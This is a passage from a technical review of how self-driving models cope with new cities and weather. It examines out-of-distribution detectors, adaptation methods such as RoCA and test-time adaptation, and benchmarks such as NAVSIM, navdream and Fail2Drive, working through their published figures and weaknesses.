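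Specialised methods can still help when a misleading clue is strong. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that trains a model for the worst of a range of plausible targets, using a few unlabelled target examples. It reports a gain of 38.9% over plain training on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually goes with the type of bird. Most of the other adaptation methods it compared did poorly, and some did worse than plain training. But Waterbirds was designed around a known misleading clue, and developers of driving models rarely know which clues will mislead. Well-tuned plain training on varied sources is still the baseline that specialised methods need to beat.

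### How a score becomes an alarm

Unlike the two previous tools, which act before the model goes into use, a detector acts during use. It scores each input for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. If 5% of familiar inputs score above the threshold, those 5% will cause false alarms. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs.

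The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the alarm catches against the share of familiar inputs that trigger it by mistake. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50%, and perfect scores give 100%.

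An AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But an operator can't work out from it how many alarms to expect at the threshold in use, or how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

### A detector for unfamiliar traffic

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, built a detector for models that predict where other road users will go. The difficulty in such a task is that nobody yet knows the correct answer when the car needs the warning. Their detector gets round this by making a prediction about something that has already happened:

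1. A program takes the last few seconds of a vehicle's movement and splits them in half.
2. The existing prediction model's encoder, which they left unchanged, reads the first half and a description of the surroundings.
3. A new decoder, which they trained on familiar traffic, predicts the second half.
4. The program compares this prediction with the recorded movement and computes an error.
5. It then calculates how sharply that error would change if the inputs to the decoder's last layer changed. The size of this gradient is the score.

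Using the gradient instead of the error may seem a needless complication. A simplified case shows why it can matter. If the decoder predicts a position with uncertainty σ, a standard error measure is

error measure = miss² / (2σ²) + ln σ

and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size miss / σ². A miss of 2 m with an uncertainty of 2 m gives an error of 1.19 and a gradient of 0.5. A miss of 0.5 m with an uncertainty of only 0.25 m gives a smaller error, 0.61, but a gradient of 8. The gradient therefore picks out confident mistakes, which are common when a model meets conditions it doesn't know.

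De Vita and colleagues tested the detector on Shifts, a collection of driving data from six locations. The test data included rain, sleet and snow, and two cities missing from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The gradient score had an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The same decoder's error had an AUROC of about 51%, hardly better than chance.

That is a clear improvement, but 71% would make a weak alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 19% of the unfamiliar scenes, compared with about 8% for the earlier method. Since each scene lasts ten seconds, that threshold would also raise about 18 false alarms per hour of familiar driving. The test combined new cities with new weather, so the figure doesn't show which of the two the method detects better.

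In a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and treated them as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, again better than the alternatives. But the unfamiliar movements often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes, and the results varied more from run to run. The researchers suspect that removing so much data disrupted the training. An alarm set to respond to high scores would miss many of the unfamiliar movements.

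### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect danger. A street with orange buses and unusual lamp posts may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to drive along. A car that stopped on every such street would obstruct traffic.

A more serious problem is that a detector that examines only inputs can't identify a concept shift, such as a different turning rule at a junction that looks the same. It can also miss ordinary mistakes. The Wayve car in Whitehall that mistook a parked vehicle for the end of a queue was in a common scene in its home city. Detection is also useless without a suitable response. For example, the Waymo car in San Antonio detected deep water but kept going.

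A shift can consist entirely of familiar inputs. If rainy nights rise from 5% to 40% of driving, each rainy-night scene may still resemble scenes in the training data. The change shows up only across many scenes, where about 400 in every 1,000 would be rainy-night scenes instead of 50. An operator therefore needs one monitor for unusual individual inputs and another for changes in how often each kind of input occurs.

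Checking predictions against what drivers then do can fill part of the remaining gap. A traffic prediction can be checked within seconds, and persistent errors can reveal that drivers behave differently in a new city even if the streets look the same. The detector of De Vita and colleagues uses some of this information by comparing a prediction with what a vehicle did next. Predictions of whether a patient will return to hospital within a month take up to a month to check.

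Another option is to train the alarm to respond to danger directly, or at least to test whether it does. De Vita and colleagues trained their detector on 10,000 drives without a collision and ran it in a simple traffic simulator. They tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a crash, using its score one second before the impact. The AUROC was 96.1% at intersections, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, and 95.8% at roundabouts, compared with 91.1%. When cars merged, nearly every method was close to perfect.

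These scores are much better than those for new cities and weather, perhaps because the moments before a crash differ more from safe driving than driving in Tel Aviv differs from driving in Moscow. The simulator is also far simpler than a street, and crashes made up half the test. One second is also a short warning, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 m in that time. That is roughly its braking distance on a dry road, which leaves the system no time to react.

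### Adapting a planner to a new city with RoCA

After an alarm warns the operator that something may be wrong, the car still needs a better plan. RoCA, a method from researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm, addresses both detection and planning by storing examples of driving situations and measuring how closely a new scene resembles them. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) attached the method to two existing planners, VAD and SparseDrive.

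A planner of this type first turns the camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe the car and each nearby vehicle. RoCA learns a codebook of these tokens, in 112 groups of 64, and pairs each one with a path from recorded driving. For a new scene, it finds the most suitable group and combines that group's paths, giving more weight to the closest matches.

The combination uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives a measure of uncertainty. With a single stored example whose similarity to the scene is k, between 0 and 1, the uncertainty is 1 − k², apart from a small allowance for noise. A scene with k = 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.19, and one with k = 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.99. High uncertainty means the codebook contains nothing much like the scene.

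During training in the source city, the planner learns from the codebook's paths as well as the correct ones. If nobody has prepared correct paths for the target city, the planner can use the codebook's paths instead and adapt from images alone. If correct paths are available, it can learn from both. The developer can remove the codebook after training, and the planner then runs as fast as before.

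The table gives the average path error in Singapore for planners trained in Boston.

| Method | Correct paths from Singapore | VAD (m) | SparseDrive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | no | 1.245 | 0.904 |
| RoCA during Boston training only | no | 1.178 | 0.791 |
| RoCA adaptation from images | no | 1.025 | 0.711 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | yes | 1.193 | 0.544 |
| RoCA adaptation with correct paths | yes | 0.946 | 0.492 |

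Adapting SparseDrive from local images alone cut its error by about 21%, while ordinary fine-tuning, a simpler method that uses correct local paths, cut it by 40%. VAD gained more from the images alone, since ordinary fine-tuning helped it little.

The uncertainty measure can also reduce how much local data a developer has to prepare. Yasarla and colleagues used RoCA to select the 15% of Singapore training scenes with the highest uncertainty, and used correct paths only for those. SparseDrive's error fell to 0.561 m, compared with 0.633 m for a random 15% and 0.492 m for the full set. The selected scenes gave about three quarters of the full set's improvement over RoCA's Boston training.

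The method can learn only so much without correct paths. The codebook's paths come from recorded driving, so the codebook can steer the planner towards a suitable manoeuvre only if it contains one. If the right response in the target is new, or if a familiar scene calls for a different response, the second teacher will be wrong as well.

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2026) presented the later version of *RoCA* at the machine learning conference ICML. It includes a closed-loop test, in which RoCA raised another planner's driving score in a simulator from 77.74 to 80.38. This shows that the benefit isn't confined to path errors on recordings, but the test doesn't involve a move to a new city. In a separate test on recordings, they moved that planner from simulated to real driving. RoCA reduced its error there from 0.98 m to 0.68 m before any adaptation, and to 0.52 m after adaptation that used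 no correct paths.

### Adapting while the car drives

RoCA mostly adapts a planner using data a developer has already gathered. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, as each new image arrives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents a version for driving models that relies on two signals, neither of which needs a person to supply correct answers.

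The first signal is the model's confidence in what it sees. If the model gives a probability q that an object is a pedestrian, its uncertainty is

entropy = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If a model gives probability q that a pedestrian is present, the entropy of its prediction is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.33 at q = 0.9. Each update moves the model towards lower entropy, on the assumption that fog or noise has made it less sure than it should be. But q = 0.1 has the same entropy as q = 0.9, so an update may make the model confident that a real pedestrian isn't there.

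The second signal helps guard against this. The program compares the car's current position with where the model planned, one frame earlier, for it to be, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

Updates change only a small set of numbers that scale and shift the network's internal signals. In SparseDrive, these are 7,680 of the 86 million parameters, or about 0.009%. The paper gives an average of 0.11% for six models, but the counts it reports work out to about 0.01%. Adaptation takes an average of 20 milliseconds per frame.

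To test SparseDrive in a new city, the researchers trained it in Boston, where its error was 0.61 m, and then ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore.

| District | Error before (m) | Error after (m) | Share of the gap recovered | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 21.3% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
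| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 9.9% | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The share recovered is the reduction in error divided by the original gap from Boston. In One-North it is (1.06 − 0.90) / (1.06 − 0.61) = 0.16 / 0.45, or 35.6%. The adapted model's error there was still almost 50% higher than in Boston. The method recovered least in Holland Village, where the original gap was largest.

The correction worked better for some changes in appearance. In artificial fog, six planners recovered an average of 57.6% of their lost accuracy, but in snow and in altered brightness they recovered only about a quarter. A small adjustment to a model's internal signals can compensate for a washed-out image more easily than it can produce a new way of turning.

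The second signal is also more informative in the recordings than it would be on the road. In a recording, the car's position shows where a human driver went, so comparing the plan with it gives the model a brief human demonstration one frame late. When the model drives, the car goes roughly where the model sent it, so the plan and the position will agree even if the plan was poor, unless the car slipped or a supervisor took over.

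Closed-loop tests therefore matter more, and their results were mixed. The researchers added heavy noise to the camera images of five planners in a simulator. Correction improved the driving score of all five, and one had collisions on four routes instead of seven. For the other four, the number of routes with a collision fell by one or didn't change. Only two of the five planners completed more routes. The test had only ten routes, and where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the best one, so a new test would probably show smaller gains.

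### Changing a safety-critical model while it runs

The strongest reason to hesitate over test-time adaptation is that a safety case describes a particular model, and adaptation changes that model. A company may spend months testing a version that is replaced within the first minute of a drive. Two cars that leave the depot with identical software can respond differently to the same cyclist an hour later if one has driven through a tunnel and the other through a storm.

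The updates can also do harm. When the researchers gave the planner UniAD noisy images and adapted it without the confidence signal, its path error fell but its collision rate rose. Yasarla and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used ordinary fine-tuning to train SparseDrive on dim images with the correct paths. Its path error in low light fell from 0.577 m to 0.547 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. Monitoring only path error would miss the rise in collisions in both cases.

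Errors can also build up, because each update starts from the result of the last. To limit this, the test-time method keeps each parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, and cancels any update that doesn't improve the match between the earlier plan and the car's present position. In one stretch of noisy driving, adaptation without these safeguards increased SparseDrive's error by 27.5% of the original loss, while adaptation with them recovered 25.8% of that loss.

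But the anchor also moves, by up to 0.001 per frame with the published settings, so 1,000 frames of updates in the same direction could move a parameter by 1.0. This could not happen in the city test because the researchers restored the original model at the start of every short scene. On a long drive, somebody would have to decide when to restore it. The researchers leave open when a car should start, pause and resume adapting.

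The cancellation rule depends on knowing where the car is. When the researchers gave UniAD position errors of around 4 m and heading errors of around 10 degrees, adaptation no longer improved its path. The rule also checks only whether a plan matches the car's past movement, so an update can pass while making a collision more likely.

A supporter can answer that the adapted model should be compared with the unchanged model in fog, which is already unreliable and so isn't safe either. In the same study, adapting on clear images did no harm on average, which is some reassurance about leaving adaptation switched on. Tight limits on adaptation also help with testing, because a developer can search the small range of permitted settings for dangerous ones before release. After an accident, investigators could reconstruct the exact model if the car had logged the changes to it, which for SparseDrive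 would take about 31 kilobytes per frame to store 7,680 numbers.

Those replies are more convincing for small corrections to the camera image than for a change of city. A company entering Singapore knows months in advance, so it can collect recordings, adapt the planner on its own computers, and test the new version before installing it on every car. Only shifts that arrive without notice, such as sudden fog or a dirty lens, give a company a good reason to let the model change during the drive, and the car can also slow down or stop then.

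## Does a driving model keep its performance in a new city or new weather?

Supporters of broad training and supporters of local checks disagree first about how much performance a model loses in a new city. If a model trained on varied data loses little, a company can enter the city without much preparation. If the loss is large or hard to predict, the company needs local tests, a simulator that covers the city, or data from its streets. The measured loss depends on the model and on which baseline score researchers use.

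### Pretraining and the move from Boston to Singapore

Naeinian and colleagues tested whether pretraining their planner's backbone differently would reduce the planner's error in Singapore. The backbone turns camera images into internal features, and the usual version first learns to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared it with 18 versions that began with self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, on either ImageNet or driving images from nuScenes. They froze nine of these after pretraining and let the other nine keep changing while the planner learned to drive.

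With the usual backbone, the planner's path error in Singapore was 9.77 times its error in Boston. Its collision rate, the share of planned paths that would have hit something, rose from 0.32% to 6.19%, or about 19 times. (The paper's abstract gives 19.43 and its table 19.34, which matches the two rates.)

The best result came from I-JEPA, a pretraining method that predicts a description of the hidden part of an image instead of its pixels. With I-JEPA pretraining on driving images in their natural wide format, the planner's error rose from 0.79 m in Boston to 0.95 m in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20, while its collision rate fell from 0.65% to 0.49%, a ratio of 0.75.

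The table gives path errors for five of the 19 backbones. DINOv2 and MAE are two other self-supervised methods.

| Backbone | Boston to Boston (m) | Boston to Singapore (m) | Ratio | Singapore to Singapore (m) | Singapore to Boston (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, labelled ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, wide driving images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
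| I-JEPA, square driving images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 6.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |
| MAE, square driving images, frozen | 1.31 | 3.69 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 1.03 |

The fall in error from 5.86 m to 0.95 m depended on the shape of the images. The same method with square images had an error of 4.05 m in Singapore. When the researchers trained the planner in Singapore instead, the square version did well in both cities, while the wide version had an error of 2.50 m even in Singapore. There is no obvious reason why wide images should help a planner trained in Boston and harm one trained in Singapore. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The experiment shows that pretraining can remove most of the loss in performance, but not that it will do so reliably.

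The home error of the best model is also uncertain. A supplementary table gives it as 1.38 m instead of 0.79 m, which would make the ratio 0.69. Several other entries for Boston in that table are identical to the Singapore results, so the table probably contains copying errors.

Another limitation is that the backbone was pretrained on images from nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. It had already processed images of Singapore's streets, although the planner had never trained on a Singapore driver's path, so the transfer wasn't strictly zero-shot. The test is closer to what a company could do by sending camera cars to a city before launch, and it is weaker evidence about performance in a city from which the company has no data.

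### Why the error ratio can mislead

The error ratio is a model's error in the new city divided by its error in the city where it was trained. A ratio of 1 means the error is the same in both cities, even if it is high. For example, a planner that ignored its cameras and always planned the same gentle path would be about equally bad in both cities, so its ratio would be close to 1.

Something similar happened to most of the planners trained in Singapore. Fifteen of the 18 self-supervised versions had a ratio of 1.11 or less when they moved to Boston, but only three of those had low errors in both cities. The other twelve had errors above 2.4 m in Singapore itself, compared with 0.87 m for the usual backbone. The DINOv2 planner in the table would be dangerous in either city, even though its ratio is 1.03.

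The I-JEPA planner's collision ratio of 0.75 has the same weakness. It looks good because the planner's collision rate in Boston was twice that of the usual planner. Its 0.49% rate in Singapore is still higher than the usual planner's 0.32% in Boston.

Comparing the planner with ones trained in the target city is more useful than a ratio. After local training, the usual planner had an error of 0.87 m in Singapore, and the best of the 19 had 0.70 m. The I-JEPA planner trained in Boston did well, with an error of 0.95 m, which is close to the usual planner's but clearly worse than the best one's.

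The loss in performance also depends on the direction of transfer. Most of the planners lost more when they were trained in Boston and tested in Singapore than the reverse. But a planner with an I-JEPA backbone, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, lost more going from Singapore to Boston, where its error rose from 0.73 m to 5.60 m. So the asymmetry doesn't depend only on the two cities.

### Easy cities and hard ones

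The same researchers ran a second test on NAVSIM, whose recordings come from four cities and whose scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for a planner that uses cameras, lidar and a conventional backbone.

| Training city | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
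| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The Boston planner scored 14 points lower in Las Vegas than the planner trained there, even though it scored higher in Las Vegas than in Boston. The Singapore planner also scored higher in Las Vegas than in Singapore, by 17 points. The Las Vegas scenes are easier, since the planner trained in all four cities also did best there, so comparing a planner's Las Vegas score with its home score can hide the harm from moving.

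In Singapore, by contrast, the local planner scored lowest of the four single-city planners, though all four scored between 41 and 45. It had only 5.8 hours of training data, compared with 73 hours for Las Vegas, which was too little for being local to help. Training a planner on all four cities raised the score in Singapore to 59.9 and in Pittsburgh from 52.9 to 75.7. This supports training on several cities, although that planner also had much more data in total, and every test city was in its training set.

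Self-supervised pretraining helped less on NAVSIM than on nuScenes. For a version of the planner without lidar, the best pretraining improved the average score in unseen cities by about 4%, and by about 3% when the training city was Singapore. With lidar, the gains were smaller and less consistent. But overlap with the pretraining images is less of a concern for the NAVSIM result, because those images did not include Las Vegas or Pittsburgh.

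### Scores that rest on familiar streets

A planner's score in the city where it was trained may also be too high. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lie within 4 m of a training scene, so the benchmark has the same weakness as a random split.

To measure the effect, they divided the same four cities into separate regions for training and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained one copy of each planner on the original training set and another on the new one, and tested both on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. These scenes were more familiar to the first copy only because it had often trained on other drives along the same streets.

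| Planner | Original training set | Separate regions | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| Baseline without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The baseline receives only the car's speed and recent movement, so it can't recognise a street. Its 1.5-point drop gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost because of other differences between the training sets.

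Most of the remaining loss came from places the first copy had trained on. DiffusionDrive's first copy was 6.9 points better than its second where one of the first copy's training drives had passed within 5 m in the same direction. Elsewhere the difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap therefore can't be explained by the original training set producing a better driver in general.

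The planners' internal maps support the same conclusion. DiffusionDrive also predicts a map of the road around the car, including areas that no camera can see. The copy trained on the original training set mapped the hidden road almost as accurately as the visible road. Since it receives only the current moment's images, it must have learned the hidden part from its training data. The gap in driving scores remained when the researchers trained planners without any map task.

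When a planner that does well overall loses only a few points on average, its serious failures can still become much more common. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero, usually because its plan left the road or hit something, almost doubled from 5.4% to 10.6%. Poh and colleagues also trained and tested the planner SparseDrive in separate regions of nuScenes. Its path error rose by a quarter, from 0.61 m to 0.76 m, but its collision rate rose about tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%.

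These tests used new streets in cities the models had trained on. When the researchers left Pittsburgh out of training, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The baseline without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. According to Poh and colleagues, it found that DrivoR lost no performance when Pittsburgh was removed, and concluded that memorised places were an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. But that experiment used a harder version of NAVSIM, which redraws some scenes from positions the recording car never occupied. It also used DrivoR, the planner that lost least in the regional test. Both results could be correct if a planner is less able to use what it has learned about a place when the scene is redrawn. Poh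 and colleagues leave open whether their effect would appear in such scenes.

### Changing the appearance and keeping the road

A rainy recording from a new city differs from a dry one from the training city in both weather and road layout, so a model's failure could come from either. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called navdream to separate the two. An image generator repainted each of 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles while keeping the road and the other vehicles in place. The styles include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur, along with stranger ones such as an old photograph.

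The study compared three versions of each of three planners. The first was the original, and the second was also trained on five of the painted styles, a form of domain randomisation. The third used DINOv3, a frozen backbone pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and its planner was not trained on any painted scenes. All three versions were tested on the five styles that the second had not seen in training.

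| Planner | Original version | Trained on other painted styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 84.5 to 76.0 | 85.2 to 81.9 | 85.7 to 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 to 80.4 | 86.6 to 82.0 | 87.3 to 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 to 82.9 | 87.9 to 85.2 | 87.8 to 87.2 |

Each cell gives the score on the original images followed by the score on the painted ones. The original planners lost between 5.8% and 10.1% of their scores, while the versions with the frozen backbone lost 1.0% or less. Training on other styles also helped, but less than the frozen backbone did. This is the strongest result in favour of broad pretraining, because it held for three planners of different designs, none of which had been trained on the painted scenes.

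Freezing the backbone was an important part of the method. In a test with a smaller DINOv3 backbone, the frozen version lost 2.2% on painted images. A version whose backbone could change during driver training did slightly better on one ordinary test but lost 7.5% on the painted images. Training on a narrow set of roads apparently undid some of what the backbone gained from a wide set of images.

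But navdream understates the difficulty of bad weather. Its painted snow doesn't hide kerbs or lengthen braking distances, and the benchmark assumes that the right path is the same in a blizzard as on a clear day, although a person would slow down in a blizzard. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can cope with unfamiliar images of a familiar kind of road, but the physical effects of bad weather have to be tested on tracks and in simulators. The result also doesn't cover new road layouts. NOMAD's starting policy received no images, and its success rate still fell by about 14 points between Boston and Singapore.

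### Counting how many conditions change

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes each drive by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. It counts how many of these factors differ between training and testing. For example, if a model is trained among cars on rural roads on dry summer days and tested among cars in a city on dry summer nights, two factors differ, the surroundings and the time of day.

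The tests used VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings to show the view from wherever the model steers the car. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. On average, moving from rural to urban roads reduced the model's success by about 31% relative to the conditions it was trained on, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and changing from dry weather to moderate rain reduced it by about 7%.

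The next table gives the average success rate as the number of changes increases. The first two models were trained on images alone, and both had a success rate of 100% in the training conditions. The other three used frozen features from large pretrained image models.

| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Vision transformer | 63% | 56% | 49% |
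| Transformer with DINO features | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 87% | 85% | 89% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89% | 88% | 90% |

As in navdream, pretrained features made a large difference, but they can be slow. BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds for each decision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 m. DINO took around 40 milliseconds, which is far more practical.

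Moving to a city at night reduced performance by 29%, slightly less than either change on its own, so the losses do not simply add up. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may help. Other results are hard to explain by the change in place, weather or season. The BLIP-2 model succeeded in 61% of dry urban drives and 81% of rainy ones, though rain doesn't normally make a city easier to drive in. Moving from autumn to spring reduced performance by 85%, while moving from summer to autumn reduced it by 10%. Since the simulator starts from real recordings, the rainy drives may well have followed easier streets. The 31% loss for urban roads and the 7% loss for rain are therefore better read as results for those recordings than as general estimates of how much a city or rain reduces performance.

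The experiment also compares more data with more varied data. The paper's headline figure is an 11.8-point gain in average success when the number of training drives rose from 5 to 14, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger from summer. With summer drives in both sets, average success rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The choice of drives mattered about as much as the number. A model trained on one autumn drive averaged 51.5% success, compared with 45.4% for a model trained on five spring drives.

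To make the BLIP-2 model's training data more varied, the researchers added new conditions. Adding rural nights raised its success on dry urban days from 61% to 70%, even though it still had no urban training data. Adding urban days to rural days raised its success in rainy city traffic from 81% to 93%. Success in the original conditions fell by less than two points. This pattern fits Kendall's argument, but the largest improvements came after the model had trained on city streets. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would have done in cities if the researchers had added ten more kinds of rural road instead.

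### New obstacles and crowded streets

Early tests in the simulator CARLA seemed to show that researchers could solve the problem of new places. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists success rates for models trained in one artificial town and tested in a second. In 2017 a model completed 83% of its trips in traffic in the first town and 38% in the second. In new weather in the first town, its success rate fell by only one percentage point. By 2019 the best model completed 99% of its trips in the second town.

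However, a new town in CARLA may contain the same cars, cones and pedestrians as the old one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore changes the obstacles and events. It uses 100 pairs of short routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA situation, and the other contains something new, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Since everything else is the same, the difference between a model's scores on the two routes measures the effect of the new element, not the difficulty of the street.

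The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in the new scenes. A rule-based driver that the researchers extended to handle those scenes lost only 1.8%, which confirms that the routes were passable.

The losses varied greatly with the kind of change. Among the four strongest models, a score combining safe driving and success fell by 7% on average when the car had to slow down for something with an unfamiliar appearance. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when the car had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting behind people walking in the road. Scores fell only slightly when the car could safely ignore the new object.

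Some failures show that the models had learned which objects usually call for a lane change or a stop, but not the general rule that a car must never drive into occupied space. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so poor vision can't explain its mistakes. It steered around a construction site perfectly, but when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. In another scene, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a street printed on it. All four strong models failed completely, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to solid objects.

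Canevaro and colleagues found a related weakness on real road layouts. They tested planners, trained on recordings from North America and Singapore, in 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. These planners, too, receive object positions instead of images. The ones trained by imitation scored highly on the usual tests but failed often in the new scenarios, especially among dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards for its own driving, lost less performance. It also coped better when the researchers added random errors to the car's movements. The study included only one such planner, so its advantage may come from something else in its design, but the result fits the earlier evidence that practice on its own mistakes helps a driving model recover.

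Better image features can't fix this kind of failure, because the planners are already given the location of everything. A company with an excellent image backbone would still need driving data, or training in simulation, that includes crowds and blocked roads.

### Whether the best model at home is best elsewhere

A company choosing between two models usually has only their scores under the conditions they were trained on. Research on image classifiers suggests that these scores can help predict which model will do better elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers on ordinary test images and on images from a different source. Accuracy was usually lower on the second set, but when plotted on a suitable scale, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line, so a classifier that did better on the ordinary images nearly always did better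 on the others. The exceptions included some artificially corrupted images and a collection of tissue slides.

If driving models behaved the same way, a developer who improved a model's score in familiar conditions could expect it to improve everywhere. As a rough check, the table uses published scores from the tests above to give the rank correlation between models' scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The correlation is 1 if the two rank orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

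| Test | Models | Rank correlation | Same model best in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second town in CARLA, 2017–19 | 6 | 0.77 | yes |
| Boston to Singapore on nuScenes | 19 | −0.03 | no |
| Unfamiliar streets on NAVSIM | 4 | 1.00 | yes |
| Painted images on navdream | 9 | 0.61 | no |
| New obstacles and events in Fail2Drive | 7 | 0.89 | no |

Scores in familiar scenes can separate good driving models from bad ones, but they are less reliable for choosing among the best. In Fail2Drive, the three weakest models in familiar scenes were also the three weakest in new ones. PlanT 2.0 had the highest score in familiar scenes, but it fell from 86.4 to 64.8 in new ones, while TransFuser++ fell from 80.8 to 67.5 and finished first. SimLingo and TransFuser++ were 0.1 points apart in familiar scenes, but SimLingo scored more than five points lower in new ones.

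The result for Singapore is worse. The usual backbone tied for second place in Boston but was second from last in Singapore, and the best planner in Singapore ranked only seventh in Boston. Many of the Boston scores were within a few hundredths of a metre of each other, so they were of little use for predicting which planner would still do well in Singapore. Mallak and Maalouf found a similar reversal. A convolutional network with a success rate of 100% at home averaged 40% elsewhere, while one that used several frames at once scored only 59% at home but averaged 47% elsewhere.

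These comparisons show that a developer can't assume Miller's finding holds for driving, and that the model with the best home score can be the wrong choice for a new city. They involve few models, some of them closely related, and use different measures of driving, so they don't show that the finding is wrong for driving in general.

### What would settle the dispute

The tests show that a model trained in narrow conditions can fail badly outside them, and that pretrained features can remove most of the performance loss due to appearance. Their results differ on how much of the loss between cities remains. They also provide little evidence about Wayve's or Waymo's models, which weren't tested. The Boston training set in nuScenes contains 2.1 hours of driving, while Wayve needed 500 hours of American data to approach its British performance. Results from a planner trained on two hours of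 driving in one city are a poor guide to the performance of one trained on recordings from many countries.

These tests also cover too little driving to detect rare crashes. All the routes in Fail2Drive add up to about 44 km, and most of the other tests last a few seconds per scene. That is enough to show that a model leaves the road in one scene in twenty, but not that it causes a serious collision every 10,000 hours.

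A company or consortium could test the claim about variety by training models on the same amount of data, say 1,000 hours, drawn from one city, then five, then 25. It would test them on the same scenes from a separate group of cities, excluded from every stage of their training, including pretraining, and compare them with a model trained on 1,000 hours from the test city itself. Training each model several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance. If Wayve's view is correct, the gap to the local model should shrink towards zero as the number of cities grows. If the gap levels off above zero, local data or local checks remain necessary however varied the training set.

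Researchers could test the other remedies in the same held-out cities. They would have one copy of the model practise on a map of the city, as NOMAD does, and adapt another to unlabelled local images, as RoCA does. The results would show how much a company can improve the model with each method before it sends out drivers to record correct paths.

The test would need many held-out cities. Suppose a share p of similar cities would cause a model serious trouble. The chance that n randomly chosen cities include none of these is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model does well in all n cities, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Wayve's road tests included 13 cities from which the company had no data. Even if its model had done well in all 13, the upper limit would be 21%. To bring the limit below 5%, a model would have to do well in 59 new cities chosen at random.

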